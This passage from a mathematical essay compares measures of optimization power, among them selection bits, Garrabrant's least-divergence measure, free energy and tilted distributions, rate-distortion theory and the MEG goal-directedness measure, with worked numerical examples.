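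Convex-linearity means that if an agent tosses a coin to decide between two plans, its score is the average of the two plans' scores. This holds exactly when the score of a distribution is the average of the scores of single outcomes, just as entropy is the average of the information content of single outcomes. An informal seventh condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", where "interesting" means that it should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about expected utility directly.

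Their Proposition 1 identifies every measure that meets the six formal conditions. Each one is the expectation, under q, of a function v that represents the same preferences as u and has an average of zero under the default. The only functions of this kind are u − EU(p) divided by some positive number, so the result amounts to

OP(p, q, u) = (EU(q) − EU(p)) / s(p, u).

Every such measure is therefore the expected utility gain divided by a scale s, which must double when all utilities double, stay the same when we add a constant to them, and vary continuously.

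To prove this, let v(x) be the score for getting outcome x with certainty. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so by convex-linearity its score is the average of v. The two invariance conditions make v the same for all utility functions that represent the same preferences. By strict monotonicity, and by continuity in the case of ties, averages of v rank distributions in the same order as averages of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero point and unit, so v = a × u + b with a positive. An agent that leaves the default unchanged must score zero, so b = −a × EU(p). Conversely, any measure of this form meets all six conditions.

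(One case needs to be left out, the utility function of somebody who is indifferent between all outcomes. If we shrink all utilities towards zero, the score stays the same because of scale invariance. At zero itself, nothing the agent does changes expected utility, so the score has to be zero, and it would jump.)

Within a single problem, where p and u are fixed, the conditions leave no room for a new measure, because all the permitted measures agree on which action optimizes more and on the ratio between any two scores. They can disagree only about comparisons across problems, which depend heavily on the choice of yardstick. Suppose the weights of the million rice grains follow a bell curve, and the rice-sorter wants a heavy grain. If the yardstick is the standard deviation of utility under the default, the rice-sorter scores nearly 5 and the world-saver scores 1. If it is the gap between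 the best and worst outcomes, both score about a half. Proposition 1 gives no reason to prefer either yardstick, and neither pair of scores reflects how much more the world matters than a grain of rice.

*Optimisation Measures* presents the proposition as "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can both meet the six formal conditions and be interesting. That seems about right, since the conditions don't contradict one another and some subtler measure might turn out to be illuminating. The essay also raises the possibility that the search is misguided. Utility functions might already be the right concept, since they measure optimization directly, whereas a probability is not itself a measure of information. It might also be better to start from a clear practical use than from an analogy with Shannon. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later defined a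 measure of how goal-directed a system is with such a use in mind, since many concerns about harm from AI depend on that property.

### Where selection bits fail the conditions

Selection bits, averaged over q, meet only three of the six conditions. Rescaling or shifting utilities doesn't change them, because they depend only on the ranking of outcomes, and they are convex-linear because they are an average.

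Continuity fails because near-ties count as full differences. In the eight-outcome example, outcome 7 scores 3 bits as long as outcome 6 is even slightly worse. Raising the utility of outcome 6 from 6 to 6.999 doesn't change that score, but raising it to exactly 7 drops the score to 2 bits. The condition for unchanged expected utility also fails, because an agent that leaves the default unchanged still averages more than zero bits.

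The coin toss between outcomes 0 and 7 has lower expected utility than getting outcome 5 for certain, but it averages more bits, so strict monotonicity fails.

### Crediting the least change that would have done as well

If all six conditions lead back to expected utility, a new measure has to give one of them up. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from "disturbance", meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of any goal, and uses relative entropy to measure it. The agent then gets credit for the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high:

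OP⁺ = the minimum of D(r||p) over all distributions r with EU(r) ≥ EU(q)

The agent that rules out the four worst outcomes moves the distribution by 1 bit and raises the mean utility to 5.5. It could have reached the same mean with about 0.60 bits by making each outcome somewhat more likely than the one below it. The agent gets credit only for this minimum divergence, because the other 0.40 bits or so weren't needed to reach that mean.

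*Optimisation Measures* writes the divergence in the opposite order, D(p||r), while the free-energy account uses the order shown here. The choice makes little difference in this example, where the opposite order gives 0.62 bits, but it matters more at the extremes. An agent that guarantees outcome 7 scores 3 bits with D(r||p) but infinitely many with D(p||r), because it has ruled out outcomes that the default allowed. However, continuity fails at the very top with D(r||p). If outcome 6 becomes exactly as good as outcome 7, the score for guaranteeing outcome 7 drops from 3 bits to 2, as it does with selection bits. The essay's Proposition 2 states that Garrabrant's measure, with the divergence in the essay's own order, meets every formal condition except convex-linearity.

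The world-saving switch shows why convex-linearity must be dropped. Setting the switch to "saved" for certain scores 1 bit, and leaving it at even odds scores 0. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between the two saves the world three times in four. Convex-linearity would give this agent half a bit, but the least divergence is 0.19 bits. The measure therefore scores distributions, but there are no scores for single outcomes that average out to these. In the analogy with Shannon, this is like having entropy without information content. More generally, tossing a coin between two improvements never scores more than the average of their scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention this weaker property, convexity, as a possible replacement for linearity.

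As defined so far, the measure gives zero to any agent that lowers expected utility. To count harm, *Optimisation Measures* subtracts the smallest change to q that would restore the default's expected utility. Under the essay's formula, an agent that rules out the four best outcomes scores about −0.62 bits. If the two distributions in the formula are swapped, the same agent scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to every outcome that could bring the mean back to 3.5.

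The essay mentions an alternative that avoids this by subtracting the smallest divergence, measured from the default, that would do at least as much harm. The score is then −0.60 bits, the negative of the helpful agent's score. The essay considers the cost of getting back suited to accidental damage, and the alternative suited to an agent that is trying to make things worse.

Garrabrant's measure depends more on utilities than selection bits do. If we raise the utility of outcome 7 from 7 to 100, the default mean becomes 15.1, and an agent that guarantees outcome 5 gets a negative score, as it should, while selection bits still give it 1.42. But the measure uses utilities only to rank distributions. Guaranteeing outcome 7 scores 3 bits whether that outcome is worth 7 or a million, and the rice-sorter still gets about 20 bits while the world-saver gets 1.

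None of the six conditions covers how several acts of optimization combine, although one of Shannon's conditions was that the information in independent events should add up. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider filling this gap the most promising direction for further work. One rule they suggest is that moving from one distribution to a third by way of a second should have the same total score as moving there directly. The least divergence breaks this rule. Moving the switch from even odds to three in four scores 0.19 bits, and moving it from there to certainty scores 0.42, for a total of about 0.6 bits, while moving it directly from even odds to certainty scores 1 bit.

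Scores for independent problems don't add up either. Suppose an agent sets one of two equally valuable switches correctly and leaves the other at even odds. The switches score 1 bit and 0 bits separately but only 0.38 bits together, because setting each switch correctly three times in four would produce the same expected utility with less divergence. Raw expected utility gain adds up in both cases, so giving up convex-linearity means losing more than the ability to score single outcomes.

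### Should a better result always count as more optimization?

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* rejected the two conditions that tie the score to expected utility: that it always rises when expected utility rises (strict monotonicity), and that it is zero when expected utility doesn't change. Suppose someone who wants to maximize their income can either take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity makes the robbery count as less optimization, although it seems much harder to pull off.

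A reply accepted that measuring difficulty would be reasonable, but gave two reasons for looking at desirability. First, we may want to credit only useful optimization, which would exclude a difficult robbery that earns the robber little and that they don't enjoy. Second, people generally choose the best option available, but don't usually look for the most difficult one, so the quality of a result is a better rough guide than its difficulty to how many options they had. The discussion left open the possibility of dropping both conditions, provided somebody first explains what the measure is supposed to capture.

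Selection bits wouldn't satisfy the commenter either, because a lower income never gets more bits than a higher one. The plain divergence D(q||p) might, because it ignores the goal and can therefore give the robbery the higher score. But ignoring the goal also means it can score harmful changes as highly as helpful ones.

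## How does the free-energy account put utility and information on one scale?

The free-energy account converts information into units of utility. When an agent changes the distribution of outcomes, the account subtracts a penalty of 1/β units of utility for each nat of relative entropy between the new distribution and the original. The agent maximizes its expected utility minus this penalty. The value of β depends on the agent, and a larger β means a smaller penalty per nat.

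Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed the account as a theory of bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide when they lack the time or computing power to find the best option. In their theory, the agent deliberates until its resources run out, and an outside observer describes the result as if the agent had traded utility against the cost of deliberation. The agent doesn't calculate this trade-off itself. As Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, subtracting the cost of deliberation from each option's utility would give the agent a new maximization problem, usually a harder one, whose own costs would need subtracting too, and so on without end.

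### Three axioms for the cost of narrowing down

Deliberation, in this theory, narrows a set of possibilities. Suppose an agent starts with a set S and ends with a smaller set T inside it. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, place three conditions on the cost:

- It is a real number that depends only on P(T|S), the probability of T given S.
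- It adds up over steps, so narrowing in two stages costs the same as doing it in one.
- It is higher when P(T|S) is lower.

Only one formula meets all three:

cost = −(1/β) log P(T|S), for some positive number β.

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, had already proved the matching result for utilities by adapting Shannon's argument about entropy. Suppose that halving the possibilities costs 1 unit, so ten halvings cost 10. Narrowing the possibilities to a tenth three times leaves one part in 1,000, which lies between nine halvings (1 in 512) and ten (1 in 1,024). The three steps together therefore cost between 9 and 10 units, or between 3 and 3.33 each. Ten such steps leave one part in ten billion, which lies between 33 and 34 halvings, so each costs between 3.3 and 3.4. As the number of steps grows,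 these bounds converge on log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and the same argument works for any other fraction. It leaves only the cost of a halving undetermined, and β sets that cost.

This is the selection-bits formula, which Yudkowsky uses to score a result and Ortega and Braun use to calculate its information cost. If S contains all the outcomes and T contains those at least as good as x, the cost is the selection bits of x multiplied by the cost per bit. Like relative entropy, this cost does not depend on whether the outcomes in T are worth having.

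The first condition is the most demanding, because it requires equally improbable targets to have the same cost. It holds in Ortega and Braun's physical model, a gas molecule in a box. At a fixed temperature, the work needed to push the molecule into part of the box depends only on the fraction of the volume that remains. The condition is less plausible for thinking, because the desk calculator and the program that solves logical formulas may hit equally improbable targets with very different amounts of computation.

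### From the cost of a set to free energy

Agents usually change how likely outcomes are instead of ruling them in or out. Ortega and colleagues model this by treating each outcome as a set of many finer possibilities, of which the agent keeps some fraction.

In the eight-outcome example, suppose the agent keeps all the possibilities in outcome 7, half of those in outcome 6, a quarter of those in outcome 5, and so on down to 1/128 of those in outcome 0. About 24.9% of the original probability remains, so the whole selection takes 2.01 bits. Among the remaining possibilities, each outcome is twice as likely as the one below it.

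The 2.01 bits have two parts. Narrowing outcome 7 costs nothing, narrowing outcome 6 costs 1 bit, and narrowing outcome 0 costs 7 bits. The average of these costs under the achieved distribution is 0.97 bits. The other 1.04 bits are the relative entropy D(q||p). In general,

−log P(T|S) = Σ q(x) c(x) + D(q||p),

where c(x) is minus the logarithm of the fraction of x that the agent keeps. To see why, note that this fraction equals P(T|S) × q(x)/p(x). Taking minus the logarithm and averaging under q gives the formula. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, uses the name "entropy tax" for the second term, which comes on top of the average cost of the separate outcomes.

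The last step is to define utility as a constant minus cost, u(x) = C − c(x)/β. Subtracting the total cost from the same constant gives the free energy:

F(q) = EU(q) − (1/β) D(q||p)

In the example, if each bit subtracts one unit of utility, then β = ln 2 = 0.693. With C = 7, outcome 7 gets a utility of 7, outcome 6 gets 6, and so on, as in the original list. The free energy is 7 − 2.01 = 4.99.

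Up to here, utilities are only costs under another name. Ortega's note then replaces them with arbitrary numbers so that the formula applies to any utility function. This is the weakest step in the derivation. If the utilities come from an agent's preferences over lotteries, the three axioms don't imply that the agent can exchange them for information at a constant rate. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a single number β can represent all the different limits on an agent's deliberation. The formula therefore seems best read as a model of bounded agents that may fit some better than others.

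An earlier version starts from behavior. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, assume that an agent is more likely to do what it finds more desirable, and apply similar axioms to gains in utility. Utility then equals (1/β) log P(x) plus a constant, which is the same conversion that Wentworth used between utility and code length. Wentworth's agent does best by getting the top outcome for certain, because it minimizes the average code length alone. Ortega and Braun's agent maximizes "free utility", which is expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices. With the entropy included, the best distribution is exactly the one that the utilities encode. Giving this agent a new goal on top of its old behavior leads to the formula for F(q), with the old behavior as the default. (The symbols vary between papers. In 2011, α stands for the temperature, 1/β,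 while in 2015 it stands for β itself.)

### The tilted distribution

The distribution that maximizes free energy is the tilted distribution,

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βu(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ p(x) exp(βu(x)).

It multiplies each default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with utility, and then divides by Z so that the results add up to one. To prove that it is the maximizer, take the logarithm of q_β(x)/p(x), which is βu(x) − ln Z(β), and substitute it into the definition of relative entropy. This gives

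F(q) = (1/β) [ln Z(β) − D(q||q_β)].

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So for positive β, the free energy is highest when q equals q_β, and the maximum is (1/β) ln Z(β). Any other q falls short of this maximum by 1/β times the relative entropy of q with respect to q_β.

With β = ln 2, the tilted distribution is the one from the last example, where each outcome is twice as likely as the one below it. It compares with other distributions as follows:

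| Achieved distribution | Mean utility | Divergence (bits) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, unchanged | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Four worst outcomes ruled out | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Tilted | 6.03 | 1.04 | 4.99 |
| Outcome 7 for certain | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Making outcome 7 certain gives the highest expected utility, but it is no longer the best option after subtracting one unit for each of its 3 bits. The tilted distribution has a much higher mean than the one that rules out the lower half, for almost the same divergence. It still gives outcome 0 a probability of 1/255, because removing that probability would increase the penalty by more than it would raise expected utility.

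Belavkin (2010), in *Optimal measures and Markov transition kernels*, shows that for a broad class of information measures, not only relative entropy, an optimal agent with a limited information budget leaves some probability on every outcome that the default allows. According to *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014), relative entropy is the only measure in this class that is additive over independent sources.

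### Limits and the certainty equivalent

As β approaches zero, information becomes so expensive that the agent leaves the default unchanged. As β grows without limit, information becomes free and the agent gets one of the best outcomes for certain. If several outcomes tie for best, their probabilities keep the proportions they had under the default. (Ortega and colleagues give a uniform distribution over the tied outcomes, which is right only if the default makes them equally likely.)

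The maximum free energy, (1/β) ln Z(β), is the agent's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility that the agent values as much as the whole choice. In the example, it is 4.99 when β = ln 2. It approaches the default mean, 3.5, as β approaches zero, and the best utility, 7, as β grows.

The same formulas work for negative β, but the tilted distribution then minimizes the free energy. As β goes to minus infinity, the distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome, and the certainty equivalent becomes the lowest utility. Ortega and Braun use negative values for an opponent, or for an observer who distrusts the default probabilities and expects worse results. For example, an even gamble between outcomes worth 0 and 7 has a certainty equivalent of 6.01 for β = ln 2, because the agent can influence the result. The certainty equivalent is 3.5 as β approaches zero, and only 0.99 for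 β = −ln 2, as if someone else were influencing the result against the agent.

Ortega and Braun use this pessimism to explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds. The choices people make in the Allais problem are harder to explain with the theory, because they fit no utility function. Ortega and Braun suggest that β might change from one choice to the next. That would explain these choices, but letting β change freely also makes the theory harder to test.

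Another reason to be careful about inferring β from behavior is that the tilted distribution depends on utility only through the product βu. An agent with doubled utilities and half the β therefore makes exactly the same choices. Ortega and colleagues show that knowing the certainty equivalent as well still doesn't determine β. Starting from β = ln 2, we can double β and move every utility halfway towards 4.99, so that outcome 0 is worth 2.50 and outcome 7 is worth 6.00. This changes neither the choice probabilities nor the certainty equivalent. Utility and information therefore share a scale only once somebody has fixed the unit of utility.

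### The least divergence for a given expected utility

Garrabrant's measure avoids this problem because it doesn't need β. It is the smallest divergence that would achieve at least the same expected utility. If the divergence is D(r||p), finding it is the free-energy problem with the required expected utility given instead of β.

Belavkin considers two problems, maximizing expected utility within a limit on divergence from the default and minimizing the divergence needed to reach a given expected utility. Tilted distributions solve both. No distribution can reach at least the expected utility of q_β with less divergence, because it would then have a higher free energy than q_β, which maximizes free energy. By the same argument, no distribution with the same divergence as q_β has a higher expected utility.

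The formula for Garrabrant's measure follows from this, although the papers on free energy predate his suggestion and the next steps are derived here. Write L(U) for the least divergence, in nats, that reaches an expected utility of U. For any β of zero or more, and any r with EU(r) ≥ U,

D(r||p) = β EU(r) − ln Z(β) + D(r||q_β) ≥ βU − ln Z(β).

Every β therefore gives a lower bound on the divergence. The best of these bounds is exact, because it is reached when q_β itself has expected utility U. So for any U from the default mean up to the highest utility,

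L(U) = the maximum over β ≥ 0 of [βU − ln Z(β)].

This is the Legendre transform of ln Z, which replaces the variable β with the expected utility U. The slope of ln Z(β) is the expected utility of q_β, so the maximum is at the β for which the tilted distribution q_β has mean utility U. A very high U may require an infinite β. For example, guaranteeing outcome 7 does, and its least divergence is the limiting value, 3 bits.

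For the agent that rules out the four worst outcomes and gets a mean utility of 5.5, the matching β is 0.46 and the least divergence is 0.60 bits. If we multiply every utility by 100, the matching β falls to 0.0046 but the least divergence is still 0.60 bits, because fitting β to the agent's mean utility removes the arbitrary unit.

The link to free energy depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. *Optimisation Measures* uses D(p||r). If the target is above the default mean and below the maximum utility, the distribution that minimizes this divergence has probabilities proportional to p(x)/(a − u(x)), for some constant a above the highest utility. This isn't a tilted distribution, so that version has no link to free energy of this kind.

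Fitting β also explains why Garrabrant's measure doesn't add up over independent problems. Free energy adds up if β is the same for every problem, since expected utility and relative entropy both add up. But in the earlier example of two switches, β is infinite for the switch the agent sets correctly and zero for the one it leaves at even odds. When we score the switches together, we have to fit a single β to both, which is ln 3 if a correct setting is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

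### What one more bit buys

The slope of L(U) is β, so near the optimum one more nat of divergence adds 1/β units of utility. This follows from differentiating βU − ln Z(β) along the curve. The terms from the change in β cancel because U is the slope of ln Z, which leaves only β times the change in U.

Returns diminish because 1/β falls as U rises. A small increase in β raises the mean of the tilted distribution by that increase times the variance of utility under it. The variance is positive unless all the outcomes that the default allows are equally good, so a higher mean requires a higher β. Belavkin proves that the highest attainable utility has this diminishing shape for other information measures too. In the eight-outcome example, the figures are:

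| Units of utility per extra bit | Mean utility | Divergence (bits) | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (β → 0) | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5.12 | 0.38 | 4.36 |
| 1 (β = ln 2) | 6.03 | 1.04 | 4.99 |
| 1/2 | 6.67 | 1.92 | 5.71 |
| 0 (β → ∞) | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The first 0.38 bits raise the mean by 1.62 units, while the last 1.08 bits raise it by only 0.33.

We can read the table in two directions. If the exchange rate between utility and information is fixed, the agent keeps changing the distribution until another bit would add less utility than the agent gives up for it, so an agent that gives up one unit of utility per bit stops at 1.04 bits. If the agent has a fixed divergence budget instead, the budget determines the slope, which is the most utility per bit the agent should give up for a slightly larger budget. *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case* (2024) describes the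 same pair of curves for mutual information, the measure that applies when an agent can observe before it acts.

### Useful and wasted change

The formulas so far also divide any agent's total change into a useful part and a wasted part. Let q be the achieved distribution and q_β the tilted distribution with the same expected utility. Then

D(q||p) = D(q_β||p) + D(q||q_β).

The first term on the right is the smallest divergence that gives this expected utility. The second is the extra divergence that did not raise it. The proof, again derived here, splits log(q/p) into log(q/q_β) + log(q_β/p) and averages both terms under q. The first average is D(q||q_β). The second is β EU(q) − ln Z(β), because log(q_β/p) depends on the outcome only through its utility. Since q and q_β have the same expected utility, the second average equals the average of log(q_β/p) under q_β, which is D(q_β||p).

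This is an analogue of Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths. Ortega and colleagues also describe the tilted distribution geometrically, as the closest to the default among all distributions with a given expected utility.

The agent that rules out the four worst outcomes wastes 0.40 bits, which Garrabrant's measure leaves out. It wastes them because it treats outcomes 4 and 7 alike and removes outcome 3 as completely as outcome 0. An agent that replaces the default with a coin toss between outcomes 0 and 7 moves the distribution by 2 bits but leaves the mean at 3.5, so it wastes both bits. For an agent that does harm, the matching β is negative, and the first term is the least divergence that would have done as much harm.

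The split also helps with the example of the robbery that pays less than a menial job. Even if the robbery has the larger total divergence, the least divergence needed to reach its income is smaller, because that income is lower. The rest of its divergence counts as waste. Each side of the disagreement over this example therefore has a number that matches its intuition.

Bits are "wasted" only relative to an ideal agent that can choose any distribution over outcomes, which real agents often can't do. Suppose an agent has only two buttons, one that gives outcomes 4 to 7 with equal probability and one that gives outcomes 0 to 3. Always pressing the first is the best it can do, yet the split counts 0.40 bits as waste. We can fix this by measuring the change in the agent's decisions instead of the change in outcomes. If a random press is the default, always pressing the better button changes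 the decision by 1 bit, and no smaller change would do as well.

### Goal-directedness as least divergence

MacDermott and colleagues treat decisions in the same way in their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, they take the most random behavior with that expected utility. This gives a family of predictions, ranging from poor pursuit of the goal to perfect pursuit. The score is how much better the best of these predicts the system's actual behavior than a uniformly random guess does.

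Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 nats under this prediction and −0.69 under a random guess, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

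For a single decision with a uniform default p, MEG equals the least divergence. The most random behavior with a given expected utility is then a tilted distribution, so the score of a system with behavior q is

MEG = the maximum over β of Σ q(d) ln(q_β(d)/p(d)) = the maximum over β of [β EU(q) − ln Z(β)],

where d ranges over the possible decisions. The right-hand side is the Legendre transform again. MacDermott and colleagues show that the best β is the one that makes the predicted expected utility equal to the actual one, which is also the condition for the least divergence. They don't compare MEG with Garrabrant's measure, so the identification is derived here. For the mouse, the decision is whether to go towards the cheese or away from it, and the divergence of (0.8, 0.2) from (0.5, 0.5) is indeed 0.19 nats.

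The two measures treat harm differently. MEG allows negative β, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same 0.69 nats as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues chose this because they were measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a goal is accidental. They also give a signed version, which is negative when the system does worse than random behavior. This matches the variant of Garrabrant's measure that subtracts the smallest divergence needed to do at least as much harm. If we allow only β ≥ 0, harmful behavior scores zero, as in Garrabrant's original proposal.

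Fitting β matters here too. If β is fixed at 1, the average log-probability for the mouse that always finds the cheese is −0.13 nats. Doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018 nats, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed after a change of units. With a fitted β, the score is 0.69 nats in both cases.

MEG also partly addresses the earlier complaint that selection bits work like a p-value. It is an average log-likelihood ratio that compares how well two hypotheses, pursuit of the goal and random behavior, predict what the system did. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the first hypothesis because β is chosen after seeing the behavior.

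MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they widened the goal from one square to four, even though the agent still acted optimally, because more policies do well on an easy goal. These results fit the idea behind the measure, but the experiments are too small to show how it works for complex systems.

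If nobody knows the system's goal, MEG can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. But if the class includes every utility function over the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as with the thirty coin flips. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining the goals over other variables, such as where the agent ends up. The score then depends on which variables the researcher includes, and a low score may only mean that the researcher left out the one the system was pursuing.

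## What changes when the agent can observe before it acts?

An agent that can observe before it acts can respond differently to different situations, so we need a distribution over actions for each possible observation. Its information cost is then the rate, which is the mutual information between its observations and its actions, rather than divergence from a fixed default.

Let p(o) be the probability of observation o, q(a|o) the probability that the agent takes action a after observing o, and u(o,a) the utility of the result. The agent chooses q(a|o) to maximize

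Σ p(o) q(a|o) u(o,a) − (1/β) I(O;A),

where 1/β is again the price of a nat in units of utility. An agent that ignores its observations has a rate of zero and pays nothing, whatever it does.

This is the rate-distortion problem, which Shannon developed in 1959 for lossy compression. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) gives the example of shrinking an image to fewer bits without spoiling how it looks. The rate is how much information the copy keeps, and the distortion is the average loss from its errors. In the decision problem, the observation replaces the image, the action replaces the copy, and lost utility replaces distortion.

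Researchers in several fields have used this mathematics for decisions. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Ruslan Stratonovich defined the value of information as the largest gain in expected utility possible with a given amount of information. Christopher Sims brought the approach into economics in 2003, where it is called "rational inattention". Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, repeat Sims's point that a psychologist may find such a model unsatisfying because it doesn't explain where the costs come from, but an economist may be glad to do without those details. Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani (2011) applied the same mathematics to agents that perceive and act in a repeating cycle.

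### From a fixed default to the best default

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, derived the rate-distortion problem from free energy. They start with an agent that is penalized for diverging from a fixed default, so its best response to each observation is a tilted version of that default. The default that gives the highest free energy, averaged over observations, is the agent's own average behavior, q(a) = Σ p(o) q(a|o). With this default, the average divergence equals the mutual information between observations and actions. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, extended the approach to hierarchies of decisions.

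The solution satisfies two equations at once:

q(a|o) = q(a) exp(βu(o,a)) / Z(o)

q(a) = Σ p(o) q(a|o)

Z(o) makes the probabilities for each observation add up to one. The equations are called self-consistent because each depends on the other's solution. To solve them, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts with any q(a) that gives every action some probability, since an action that starts at zero would stay there. It computes q(a|o) from the upper equation, averages the results to get a new q(a), and repeats. Each step optimizes one distribution with the other held fixed, so the objective never falls, and the process converges to the maximum.

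Suppose an agent sees a fair coin and gets 1 unit of utility for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. Let β = ln 8, so that the tilt multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 8 before normalization. If the agent starts with a default probability of 0.9 for "heads", it says "heads" with probability 0.99 when heads shows and 0.53 when tails shows. The average, 0.76, becomes the new default. Repeating the update gives defaults of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.52, which converge to 0.5. The agent then names the correct side with probability 8/9, whichever side shows.

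### What half a bit buys

By symmetry, the best way to match a fair coin on a limited budget is to be right equally often on heads and tails. If the agent is right with probability s, its rate in bits is

1 − H(s), where H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s).

We can turn this around to find the best success rate for each budget:

| Rate (bits per toss) | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
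| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

The first half bit adds 39 percentage points of accuracy, and the second half adds only 11. The first hundredth of a bit adds almost 6, because for small advantages the rate grows with the square of the advantage over guessing. At 89% accuracy, which takes half a bit, β is close to ln 8, so an agent stops roughly there if each bit reduces its utility by a third of a unit.

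A sensor that reports the wrong side 11% of the time gives an agent half a bit per toss. Shannon's theory also applies this figure to ordinary messages. Suppose a helper watches 1,000 tosses and may send 500 yes-or-no signals to somebody who has to guess every toss. If the helper reports the first 500 tosses, the guesser gets those right and about half of the rest, or about 750 in all. Reporting which side won the majority in each group of three tosses also gets 75% right, but uses only a third of a signal per toss. Codes that handle long runs of tosses together can do better. With 500 signals per 1,000 tosses, they can get as close as we like to 890 correct guesses if the runs are long enough, and no code can beat that on average.

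An agent can receive more information than it uses. When the helper reports only the first 500 tosses, the guesser receives half a bit per toss on average and is right 75% of the time, but a 75% success rate needs only 0.19 bits per toss. That is also the mutual information between the coin and the guess if we ignore which tosses the helper reported. The rate counts the information that shows up in the agent's actions, which can't exceed the information in the signal, however the agent processes it.

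### When it pays to ignore a difference

The first bits of information don't always raise expected utility as much. Genewein and Braun give an example with two equally likely tasks. One action is worth 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another is worth 0 and 1, a third is worth 0.7 in both, and a fourth is worth nothing in either. If the penalty per bit of information is small, the agent picks the best action for each task, which gives a utility of 1 at a rate of 1 bit. When the penalty is large, it always picks the action worth 0.7, at a rate of zero.

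The switch between the two is sudden. In Genewein and Braun's simulation, it happens when the penalty on information is 1/β ≈ 0.55, or about 0.38 units of utility per bit. At a slightly lower penalty, the agent uses only the two specialized actions, matches them to the task about 86% of the time, and has a rate of about 0.41 bits. At a slightly higher penalty, it stops distinguishing the tasks altogether. An agent with a fixed budget below 0.41 bits does best by mixing the two ways of behaving, so its utility rises linearly with its budget up to that point.

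They regard this as a simple model of abstraction, which they think results from limited capacity rather than extra intelligence. In another example, the actions are patterns of black cells on a 3-by-3 grid. The first task rewards black cells but requires one row and one column to stay white, so nine patterns are best, each with four black cells. The second task rewards any pattern with exactly four black cells, of which there are 126. The third rewards larger even numbers of black cells, so the best patterns have eight.

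When β is fairly high, the agent answers the second task using only the nine patterns that also suit the first. It then needs to know only whether it faces the third task, so its rate is 0.92 bits if the three tasks are equally likely. Using all 126 patterns equally often in the second task would raise the rate to 1.46 bits without raising the utility.

### Responsiveness and what was built in

The derivation from free energy allowed the agent to have the best possible default. If we keep some other default p(a), such as a random action, the average divergence from it splits into two parts:

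Σ p(o) D(q(a|o)||p(a)) = I(O;A) + D(q(a)||p(a))

The left side is the average divergence from the default over all observations. The right side is the rate plus the divergence of the agent's average behavior from the default. The identity follows from splitting log(q(a|o)/p(a)) into log(q(a|o)/q(a)) + log(q(a)/p(a)) and averaging both terms over observations and actions. The average behavior is the best default because the last term's average is never negative and is zero when p(a) = q(a).

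The rate measures how much the agent's behavior varies with what it sees. The last term measures how special its behavior is before it has seen anything. Suppose an agent has eight buttons, only one of which wins, and it always presses the winning one, while the default is to press a button at random.

| Where the winning button is | Average divergence (bits) | Rate (bits) | Built in (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
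| Always button 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Button 7 or 8, equally often | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Any of the eight, equally often | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Each of these agents scores 3 selection bits, because a random press wins one time in eight. But if button 7 always wins, the agent doesn't need to observe anything.

An agent that always performs the same action therefore has a rate of zero, but it can have any number of selection bits if that action is good enough. For example, a device that opens a safe by entering a fixed 50-digit binary combination scores 50 bits against random digits, although it would enter the same combination into any other safe. Both measures are needed to describe the device, because it has the same rate as one that does nothing and the same number of selection bits as an expert safecracker who can open every safe of that type.

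The device's 50 bits presumably came from its builder looking up the combination. If we treat the builder and the device together as the agent, and the combination as something that could have been different, the same 50 bits count as rate. So whether bits are "built in" depends on when our analysis starts. But the bits don't have to come from an observation at any stage, because a builder who chose the digits at random and was extraordinarily lucky would have made an identical device.

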